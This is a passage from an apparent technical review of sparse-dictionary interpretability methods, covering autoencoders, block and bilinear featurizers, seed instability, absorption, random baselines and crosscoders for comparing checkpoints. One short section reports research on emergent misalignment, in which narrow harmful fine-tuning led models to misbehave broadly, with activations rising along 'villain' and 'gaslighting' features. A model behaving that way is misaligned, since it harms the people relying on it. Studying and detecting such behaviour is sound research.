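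Engels and colleagues also produced a similar floor without adding any curved features. They started from the reconstructions of a trained dictionary, which are sparse sums of straight atoms by construction. They passed these through the same autoencoder with some atoms removed, and added random noise to either its input or its output. The resulting curves looked like those for real activations. Noise in the output, which imitates the autoencoder's own errors, had a correlation of 0.90 with the size of the nonlinear part. Noise in the input, which imitates a dense component of the activation that no sparse sum can represent, mainly affected the linear part.

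Curvature, dense activity and the autoencoder's errors could all contribute to the floor. Engels and colleagues tested one possible source of error by replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for better combinations of the same atoms. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A poor choice among the available atoms is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the atoms themselves may still be wrong. A large residual could contain a new feature, but it is not evidence of one.

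### Dictionaries with larger units

Several recent methods build multidimensional units into the dictionary, so they do not have to be assembled afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces each atom with a block of *b* directions. Its method, called a block-sparse featurizer, measures the length of an activation's coordinate vector within each block and keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length. Coordinates can be negative, so a block covers its whole subspace instead of a wedge of it. For the weekday circle, a block of two directions has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The length of this vector is always 1, so the block is equally active for every day, and a plot of the coordinates shows the ring.

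On artificial data with known shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of each shape's variation, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. Fel and colleagues also applied the method to image models and found that, in InceptionV1, the well-known neurons for curved lines at different angles all read from one continuous shape. As in the network that learned modular addition, someone who labeled each neuron accurately would still miss the larger feature.

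Researchers still have to choose the block size. Judging by reconstruction alone favours large blocks, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits different block sizes needed to describe the activations. By this measure, most concepts in the vision model DINOv3 took two to four dimensions.

An independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) was less favourable. They used 64 straight and 64 curved features in 128 dimensions and gave the method 256 blocks of three directions each. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder of equal size, with and without grouping the autoencoder's atoms after training.

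| Method | Variation recovered, independent features | Variation recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 36% | 36% |
| Atoms grouped by their values | 60% | 41% |
| Atoms grouped by partial correlation | 65% | 59% |
| Blocks | 77% | 77% |

Grouping atoms afterwards worked fairly well until features occurred together, when the grouping methods mistook different features for parts of the same one. Blocks did not have this problem, but some curved features still split between two blocks, each covering dimensions that the other missed. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, even with exactly one block per feature, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four split every feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for a feature during training, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

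They had no such success with blocks of different sizes. When every block has three directions, up to three unrelated straight features can share one block. They calculated that a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks would have a lower loss if each feature were assigned to the ideal block. In training, however, larger blocks ended up with features that belonged in smaller ones, and correcting for size caused the opposite error. Once a feature had settled in a block, it stayed there, because moving it would have temporarily raised the loss. An observer therefore cannot yet rely on training to find a feature's dimension.

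Bilinear autoencoders allow the dimension to vary. In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a unit's value is a weighted sum of squared projections,

*z* = λ₁(*v*₁·*h*)² + λ₂(*v*₂·*h*)² + …,

where the *v*'s are directions at right angles and the weights λ can be negative. Units of this kind can respond to ellipsoids and other curved regions. As *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) explains, any weighted sum of them is again a quadratic function, so researchers can combine units and work out the resulting shape from the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

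A circle needs one unit with two directions. The unit's value is cos² θ + sin² θ = 1 for every day, so it detects the circle as a whole but not which day it is. To recover the day, an observer has to project the activation onto the unit's two directions. Squaring also discards the activation's sign, so no combination of such units can distinguish opposite points on a circle around the origin.

In the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B, units that could combine a few directions reconstructed activations better than units with one direction each. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the units that combined directions. In one unit, uses of the word "drug" appeared among coffee, smoking and alcohol. But when Dooms and colleagues let units combine any number of directions, most units spread over many dimensions, so the small, readable shapes depend partly on a limit the researchers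 imposed. They have not yet tested whether changing these units alters the model's behaviour as expected.

A dictionary could also consist of points, with each activation a weighted average of nearby ones. This suits a single curve but not a sum of several. If an activation combines a day and a month, points near the data have to represent combinations such as "Tuesday in March", which takes 7 × 12 = 84 points instead of 7 + 12 = 19. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points generally lie far from the shape of either feature, so a single set of points cannot separate the two.

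Even when a group of directions has room for a multidimensional feature, training may not put the whole feature in that group. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) addresses this problem by using annotated objects in images to guide what each group learns. This may help gather a known object into one group, but it reintroduces a list of human concepts and doesn't help with features that correspond to none of the annotated objects.

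| Method | Unit | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One direction | Number of atoms; limit or penalty on active atoms |
| Ising grouping | Set of existing atoms | The dictionary; treatment of each atom as on or off |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Flat subspace | Block size; number of blocks; limit or penalty on active blocks |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic function | Quadratic form; number of units; limit on directions per unit |
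| Guided group featurizer | Group of directions | Group structure; annotated objects |

These choices affect which changes an old dictionary can reveal. A block fixes a subspace but not the arrangement of points within it. Suppose further training put scrambled weekdays into calendar order around their circle. A plot of their coordinates in a two-dimensional block fitted beforehand would show the new order. The value of a bilinear unit for the circle would not show it, because that value would stay at 1 throughout, but plotting the days along the unit's two directions would. If training instead spread the days into a third dimension, the two-dimensional block would not capture the new part, which would go into the residual unless another block covered it.

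## Whether the features found belong to the network or to the method

Researchers choose the number of atoms, the sparsity limit and the size of any blocks, so a dictionary may reflect their choices as much as it reflects the network. Sceptics raise the same worry about neurons and lists of concepts, and their most general argument is about coordinates.

### Coordinate freedom

An invertible matrix can change a layer's coordinates without affecting the output if the next weights undo it, and the same holds for any invertible function *T*. Suppose the early layers produce *T*(*h*) instead of the activation *h* = *f*(*x*), and the later layers, *g*, first apply *T*⁻¹. The output is

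*g*(*T*⁻¹(*T*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)),

the same as before. Two observers could therefore record different numbers inside networks that behave identically, and nothing in the activations alone would settle whose coordinates were right. On the strictest version of this view, an interpretation should rely only on structure that survives every such change.

Few properties of a network's features stay the same under every smooth invertible change of coordinates. For example, the change (*a*, *b*) → (*a*, *b* + *a*²) turns the straight line *b* = 0 into a parabola, so if all such changes were allowed, the dispute between straight and curved features would lose its meaning. Sparsity would also lose its value as evidence, because an observer could always choose coordinates that make a layer's computation look sparse. But no invertible change can separate two inputs that a layer has merged, such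 as (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the exclusive-or network. A closed loop also remains a closed loop under any smooth invertible change.

The architecture removes much of this freedom. A layer normally takes weighted sums of its input, and after a change like the parabola it would need another operation before those sums. If the network must keep its form, only linear changes remain, and an activation function applied to each neuron separately rules out most of those. Under a linear change *M*, the sparse description *h* = *Az* becomes *Mh* = (*MA*)*z*. The atoms change, but the feature values *z* do not, so each feature is active on the same inputs as before.

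An invertible matrix *M* can change the overlap between directions. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but *M* can leave the first unchanged and send the second to (0, 1), which makes them perpendicular. *M* can also change squared error, so an autoencoder trained on *Mh* might learn different features from one trained on *h*. An observer therefore needs a further assumption to pick out a frame, such as one about the architecture, sparsity or the measure of distance. The sceptic's argument does not show that every such assumption is arbitrary.

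### The bad lot

A list of human concepts has a further problem, which Räz describes as a version of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. The best explanation in a limited set can still be false, because the true one may not be in the set.

The overlap score behind the aeroplane unit's label shows how this could happen. Suppose a unit detects shiny tubes, which are not on the list. If tubes and aeroplanes each cover 100 square centimetres of some photographs and share 30 of them, they cover 170 in total, and the unit's score for "aeroplane" is 30/170, or 18%. That is about twice the real unit's score of 9.0%. A good score for a listed concept therefore does not rule out a better match missing from the list.

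People can inspect the images instead of using a list, but they must then decide what the unit means. The same patch of a photograph can show a fuselage, a tube and a reflective surface. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. More examples rule out some interpretations, but any finite set of examples fits many concepts. Dictionaries have the same problem, because an autoencoder finds atoms without a list but someone still has to label them from examples.

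In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) describes a harder case, in which a network might form a "functional concept proxy" for a feature that generalizes well but for which no human yet has a concept. Such a proxy is an internal structure that gives the network some of the abilities that a concept gives a person. A fixed list of human concepts would miss this kind of feature, and adding more human concepts would not help. A label in ordinary words might also mislead. This case is a possibility rather than a measured result.

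As a remedy, Räz proposes combining methods that make different mistakes and trusting what they agree on. Agreement is useful only to the extent that the methods are independent, and two autoencoders with the same kind of encoder may miss the same features. Another remedy is to test the methods on synthetic data with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) explains why. An encoder's design determines the possible shapes of the region where an atom is active. In the simplest design, an atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose cold, mild and hot weather lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line, and nothing else in the activation distinguishes them. An atom can then be active for cold alone or for hot alone, but not for mild alone. The lack of an atom for mild weather would be due to the encoder, and the network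 might still use mild weather as a category. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that whether each atom responds to one concept depends on how well the encoder's built-in assumptions match the data.

### Different random seeds

If a dictionary recovers the network's features, training it again from different random weights should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms on the same text in the same order, and paired the atoms across the dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder weights and its direction were both matched to the same partner, with an overlap of at least 0.7 for each.

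Only 42% of the atoms met this standard. For dictionaries of 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Two dictionaries fitted from different seeds, one before a period of training and one after, could therefore have mostly unmatched atoms even if the network had not changed.

The threshold of 0.7 came from the data, where the atoms formed a well-matched cluster and a poorly matched one. Random directions in thousands of dimensions rarely overlap by even 0.1, so chance does not explain the matches. But an overlap of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so matched atoms can still point in quite different directions. An atom halfway between two perpendicular features overlaps each by 0.71, so it could count as a match for either.

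Some of the unmatched atoms were meaningful. One responded to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, although its partner in the other dictionary overlapped it by only 0.27. Using more seeds reduced the share of unmatched atoms slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the atoms in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

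Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each atom reappeared. Matching atoms by direction alone, with the same 0.7 threshold, they found that 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten billion tokens instead of one billion still left about 8% unstable.

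Removing stable atoms damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capitals or punctuation. Instability is therefore less of a problem for explaining most of what a model does than for finding new features, which may also be rare and have small effects at first.

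Stability does not show that an atom is one of the network's features, either. Only 0.3% of atoms were unstable in autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty, but these autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity. Principal component analysis normally returns the same axes every time it is run on the same data, and few researchers think those axes are the network's features.

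### Splitting, composition and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 atoms. They added atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some atoms, including one for the phrase "make sure", reduced the error, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated existing atoms, but they could replace those atoms without harm.

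The first result shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, as expected. Atoms in larger dictionaries also often combined features that a smaller one had kept apart, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six atoms, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger one can use nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", so only one has to be active.

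A sparsity penalty rewards combining "blue" and "square" into one atom even if the network keeps colour and shape separate. If the two features have perpendicular directions and each has value 1, the values in the two-atom description add up to 2. A single atom halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the larger dictionary gives a sparser description without revealing anything new about the network.

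To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 atoms from the first. It described each direction with about four of 2,304 more basic atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the basic atoms, a language model picked the right original atom from five choices 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

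These results are good evidence that many atoms share interpretable parts. They are weaker evidence that an atom such as "Einstein" consists entirely of those parts, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues leave open whether a unique set of basic features exists.

Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models by trying to recover features such as "starts with L" from one atom, then from two. The second atom improved the result sharply for L, which suggests that the feature had split, but made little difference for N.

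In absorption, an atom appears to track a general feature, such as "starts with L", but does not activate on some examples that have it. If the dictionary also has an atom for the word "lion", that atom can include the direction for "starts with L", so the general atom need not be active as well. An observer who relied on the general atom would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the first letter of "lion". Absorption was more common in dictionaries with more atoms and in those with fewer atoms active at a time.

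A method that decomposes the network's weights may depend less on its size setting. Shi and colleagues describe adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits weights into simple components and tries to ensure that removing any combination of those judged unimportant barely changes the output. In a language model with about 67 million parameters, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components even when researchers varied the number available eightfold. In comparable dictionary methods, the number used rose with the number available. But a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically, so the stable count is not yet evidence that the components are correct.

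### Almost random dictionaries

Since the correct features of a language model are unknown, researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dictionary could score well without learning the right directions.

They began with artificial data whose features were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the dictionaries had the correct number of atoms and average sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none,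 so the choice of sparsity rule alone can determine whether a method recovers the features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 73,728 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, some of them with restrictions. One dictionary kept its atoms at their random starting directions, another required each atom to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, and a third kept its encoder random. The scores below are for BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 160 active atoms. "Probing" means predicting a known property of a text from one or five atoms. "Editing" means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

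| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of atoms kept near their starting directions scored 0.88 for accuracy, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained atoms. These results make it hard to treat a good score on any one of these tests as proof that a dictionary has found the network's features.

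These results are less damaging than the phrase "almost random" suggests. An atom with an overlap of 0.8 with its random start can still have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong learned component. The two dictionaries with restricted atoms also had freely trained encoders, which determine when each atom is active, so it is not surprising that their activity was easy to describe. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of atoms had description scores above 0.7.

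No restricted dictionary matched the fully trained one on every score. In all 30 comparisons, across three layers of two models, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones. They did significantly better at probing with one atom in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. Explained variance is the most reliable of these scores for distinguishing trained dictionaries from restricted ones, but the artificial data show that it can be high even when a dictionary misses most features.

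### Random networks and known features

A different control is to apply the whole method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

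Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2. Dictionaries for a version with random weights could still get good description scores, but few of their atoms reappeared across seeds. Comparing atoms across seeds therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that the description scores could miss.

Board games allow a more direct test because the correct state of the board is known. In a study of chess that Shi and colleagues review, the best dictionaries for a trained transformer scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries of an untrained one. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the trained network represented more about the board than its dictionaries recovered. The dictionaries' score also depended on whether the researchers counted pieces still on their starting squares. At an early layer, it was 0.52 with those pieces and 0.01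 without them.

Random dictionaries also do worse than trained ones when researchers have to reproduce a specific change in behaviour by editing only a few atoms. These tests give good reason to think autoencoders find something the network has learned, but they don't establish that the atoms are the right units for describing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a random network a low bar because several incompatible explanations may all clear it.

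### Three tests of the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues think a real set of features can explain much of this variation. Their recovery theorem implies that small dictionaries should contain the most common features, and that larger ones should keep these while adding rarer ones. They tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

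The first prediction was that atoms in a small dictionary would persist in all larger ones. Of the 4,096 directions in a mid-sized dictionary, 73% for Google's Gemini model and 69% for Nvidia's Nemotron model had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues matched atoms by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

This is consistent with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, because common features could be stable while most of a large dictionary varied from seed to seed. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 atoms, or 2% of the largest dictionary. With a threshold of 0.7, some of the persistent atoms could also be mixtures, such as "blue square" in one dictionary matched with "blue" in another.

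The second prediction was that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on five collections, including one of datasets built from Wikipedia and one of datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal components. Requiring each atom to have only one possible partner barely changed the range for dictionaries, which was then between 25% and 57%, so ambiguous matches do not explain the overlap.

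Principal components are a useful baseline but an easy one to beat, because they must be at right angles and small changes in the data can rotate them when several have similar variance. A random version of each embedding model would have been a harder baseline. Some pairs of collections also shared texts, because the full collection included the other four.

The third prediction was that a general feature lost in a medium-sized dictionary would return in a large one. Peng and colleagues tested this on prefixes, places and biological species. On average, the two largest dictionary sizes gave the best recovery at every level of these hierarchies. The table shows the percentage of examples of each two-letter prefix on which the Gemini atom that best represents "starts with a" is active.

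| Atoms in dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

They explain the dip by treating some atoms as "molecules", or mixtures of the true features. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With only one atom for these features, a dictionary learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom is active for both animals. With three, it can separate all the features. The Einstein atom could also be a mixture that a less constrained dictionary would separate.

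This result is hard to interpret because the sparsity limit also changed, from 32 active atoms in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active atoms in the smaller dictionaries, the dip in the "starts with a" feature disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active atoms. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared fit this explanation, since their size grew 128-fold while the average number of active atoms stayed between 35 and 44.

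In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, however, allowing 80 active atoms instead of 32 increased the share of unstable atoms from 5% to 12%. The two results come from different models and measure different things, but together they show that researchers do not yet have a simple rule for choosing the sparsity limit.

The tests support the existence of common features that do not depend on one dictionary's size or training text. It is less clear whether this holds inside a language model, because Peng and colleagues studied finished embeddings and left the residual stream to later work. They also found that about 11,000 features in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries were active on nearly the same texts. This comparison, which does not depend on either model's coordinates, is good evidence that the features are not peculiar to one model. However, the features could reflect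 the structure of the texts rather than anything either network uses.

### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

Atoms can change while the structure they describe stays the same. If two perpendicular directions are rotated by 45° within their plane, they still span that plane, but each old direction overlaps the new ones by only 0.71. In more dimensions, a rotation could bring every individual match below the threshold. Different seeds could also choose different groups of atoms to span the same curved feature, as we would expect from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

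Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for part of this explanation. The unstable atoms of one GPT-2 dictionary lay mostly in a subspace that also described the unstable atoms of other dictionaries well. They also created artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many straight features into a few dimensions can therefore cause instability without any curve. The features in the plane also violate the geometric condition in Peng and colleagues' theory, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

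The subspace in GPT-2 had an effective dimension about 59% to 65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. A random subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so agreement between subspaces of that size is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues also found close agreement when they compared fewer dimensions, which is stronger evidence. They don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable atom.

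Even if it did, it would not justify the usual practice of labelling and changing atoms one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues make this objection. They add that groups of atoms do not clearly rescue the method, because the best restricted dictionaries scored only 3% to 8% lower, in relative terms, than trained ones when probing with five atoms. But that test picks the five most useful atoms for a known concept, so it does not show whether a larger group traces a curve. Peng and colleagues argue that curves need not be evidence against straight features. Small sets of their atoms reproduced the shapes for dates and colours, and correlations between the activations of straight features can be enough to produce such shapes.

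To separate these explanations, one could train many dictionaries on one layer, group their unstable atoms by when they are active, and look for a small subspace that each group shares across seeds. One could then vary the dictionary size and sparsity limit, and plot new activations within each subspace.

| Explanation of instability | With more atoms and a suitable sparsity limit | Activations in the shared subspace |
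|---|---|---|
| Each seed finds a different selection of rare straight features | Atoms become stable | No small shared subspace |
| Many straight features crowd a few dimensions | Atoms may remain unstable | Points lie along separate rays when one feature is active |
| The atoms cover a curved feature | Atoms may remain unstable | Points follow a curve or surface |
| The atoms are artefacts of the method | No reliable improvement | No pattern beyond that in a random network |

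The plots alone could not show whether the network uses a continuous curve or separate features, since correlated straight features can also trace a curve. The researchers would also have to move activations along the suspected curve and compare the effect with moves of equal length across it and in unrelated directions. If the network uses a continuous curve, moving along it should take the output through the intermediate values in order. If it uses separate features, changing one while holding the others fixed should have a specific effect, and points between the rays should act as mixtures. If no movement within the subspace has more effect than a movement in an unrelated direction, the subspace may be a reproducible property of the activations that the network does not use.

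## Whether features acquired in later training can be detected

Researchers can't reliably find features acquired in later training by fitting one dictionary before the training and another after it, then looking for atoms that only the second contains, because so many atoms change from one random seed to the next. They therefore try to use the same dictionary for both versions of a network. They can keep the old dictionary, apply one from the end of training to earlier checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), or fit a single dictionary to both versions at once.

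### A new feature on the diagonal

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one feature along each axis. A dictionary fitted at this point has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). Further training adds a feature along the diagonal, so an input with only that feature produces the activation (0.71, 0.71).

If the dictionary can use two atoms at a time, it reconstructs the activation perfectly by giving each a value of 0.71. There is then no error to indicate a new feature, and the active atoms describe an input with both old features at moderate strength. If only one atom can be active, the reconstruction is (0.71, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.71), which has half of the activation's squared length. Whether the new feature leaves a residual therefore depends on a sparsity limit chosen before the feature existed.

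A residual can also point to the wrong feature. Suppose there is a third neuron, with an old feature and an atom along its axis, and an input contains this old feature at a value of 0.5 as well as the new one. The activation is (0.71, 0.71, 0.5). If only two atoms are allowed, the dictionary uses both on the new feature and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). That residual is the old feature, which the dictionary already contains.

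Another clue is how often the first two atoms are active together. If each old feature occurs independently in one input in 100, both occur in one input in 10,000. A new feature that occurs in one input in 1,000 would raise that rate elevenfold, but so would two old features that had begun to occur together. Plotting the two atoms' activations against each other might distinguish these cases, since old features of varying strength would scatter the points between the axes, while a single new feature would keep them on one line.

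An observer who has both versions of the network can also run the same input through each and subtract the old activations from the new ones. If nothing else has changed, the difference is (0.71, 0.71), which is the new direction.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained dictionaries on two open models before fine-tuning them, averaged the change in activations over a common set of prompts, and projected the average onto the original dictionary atoms. Activations had increased along the atoms for villains and for gaslighting.

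This method can detect growth in old features, but it cannot identify new ones. In the diagonal example, projecting the difference onto the old atoms gives 0.71 for each, which would look like growth in two old features.

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a dictionary of 512 atoms to the finished language model Pythia-12B, then applied it to 25 checkpoints from its training. They used exam questions from many academic subjects and allowed one active atom per question. During the first 1,000 training steps, fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active. The share later rose unevenly to above 99%, with a fall of 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and a rise of 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps.

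The final figure is close to guaranteed, because the dictionary came from that checkpoint. The early figures may be low because the network had not yet learned the concepts, or because it stored them along directions that later moved. Sawmya and colleagues suggest a reorganization of features as one possible cause of the dip, which would fit the second explanation. Some atoms for physics and law were also active from the first steps, when the network could have learned almost nothing about either subject, so an active atom doesn't prove that the concept is there. A dictionary from the end of training also has no atoms for features that the network learned early and then lost.

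### How a crosscoder works

In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which fits one set of features to two or more versions of a network together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used it to compare checkpoints. For two versions, the procedure starts by running the same text through both and collecting their activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, from the same layer. An encoder combines them into a single list of feature values:

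*z* = ReLU(*E*₁*h*₁ + *E*₂*h*₂ + *b*).

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list:

*ĥ*₁ = *D*₁*z* + *b*₁ and *ĥ*₂ = *D*₂*z* + *b*₂.

Feature *i* therefore has one value, *z*ᵢ, but two vectors, *u*ᵢ for the first version and *v*ᵢ for the second. These vectors can have any length, unlike the atoms of an ordinary dictionary, and the length determines how much the feature contributes to each version. Training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty,

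λ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. After training, the decoder-norm ratio compares the two lengths:

*r*ᵢ = ‖*v*ᵢ‖ / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖).

A ratio near 0 marks a feature as specific to the first version, a ratio near 1 as specific to the second, and a ratio near 0.5 as shared.

A crosscoder can find the diagonal feature even when two features are allowed to be active at once, a setting in which the old dictionary failed. An input with only the new feature produces (0, 0) in the old network and (0.71, 0.71) in the new one. The two old features have the same vectors in both networks, so using them to reconstruct the new activation adds error to the reconstruction of the old one. The lowest total squared error they can reach is 0.5, when each has a value of 0.35. A third feature with *u* = (0, 0) and *v* = (0.71, 0.71) removes this error, and its ratio is 1.

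But the ratio ignores direction. If an old feature turned from one axis to the other without changing length, its ratio would stay at 0.5. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model and a small dense model on the same text. They found that a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two vectors were nearly at right angles, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. That doesn't follow from the angles alone, because two networks that start from different random weights have no common coordinates and could store the same feature in unrelated directions. The angle is more informative for two checkpoints of one network, which share coordinates because the later one was trained from the earlier.

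### Grammar features during pretraining

Bayazit and colleagues followed Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, through pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They used crosscoders with 16,384 features to compare activations from the middle of the model at checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, in pairs and in threes. The model's accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level.

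To measure a feature's effect on agreement, Bayazit and colleagues took the start of a sentence that one verb form completes correctly and another wrongly, and calculated

*m* = log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(correct).

A feature's indirect effect is how much *m* increases when the feature is set to zero. If removing a feature lowered the probability of the right verb from 0.8 to 0.6 and raised that of the wrong verb from 0.1 to 0.3, *m* would rise from −2.08 to −0.69, an effect of 1.39. They estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature. They then divided the absolute value of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of these values across the checkpoints compared, and called the result the relative indirect effect.

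| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, the most important features shifted from those for particular words and fragments to those for whole grammatical classes, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the important features at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens were common to both points, but many affected agreement at only one. The test score alone would not have revealed these differences.

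After 6 billion training tokens, the multilingual model BLOOM had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English, and most of the features common to several languages detected punctuation. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the most important agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to overlap much more, although accuracy hardly changed. Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement rules are more complex, still had more language-specific features.

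The relative indirect effect measures how much the model uses a feature, so a value near zero at an early checkpoint could mean that the feature was absent or that later layers did not yet act on it. It also takes absolute values, so a feature that helped agreement at one checkpoint and hurt it equally at another would look evenly shared. Because Bayazit and colleagues selected features by their effect on agreement, they could find only features relevant to a test they had chosen in advance. They also caution that gradient estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal effect and that labelling the features is somewhat subjective.

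### Old features that look new after chat training

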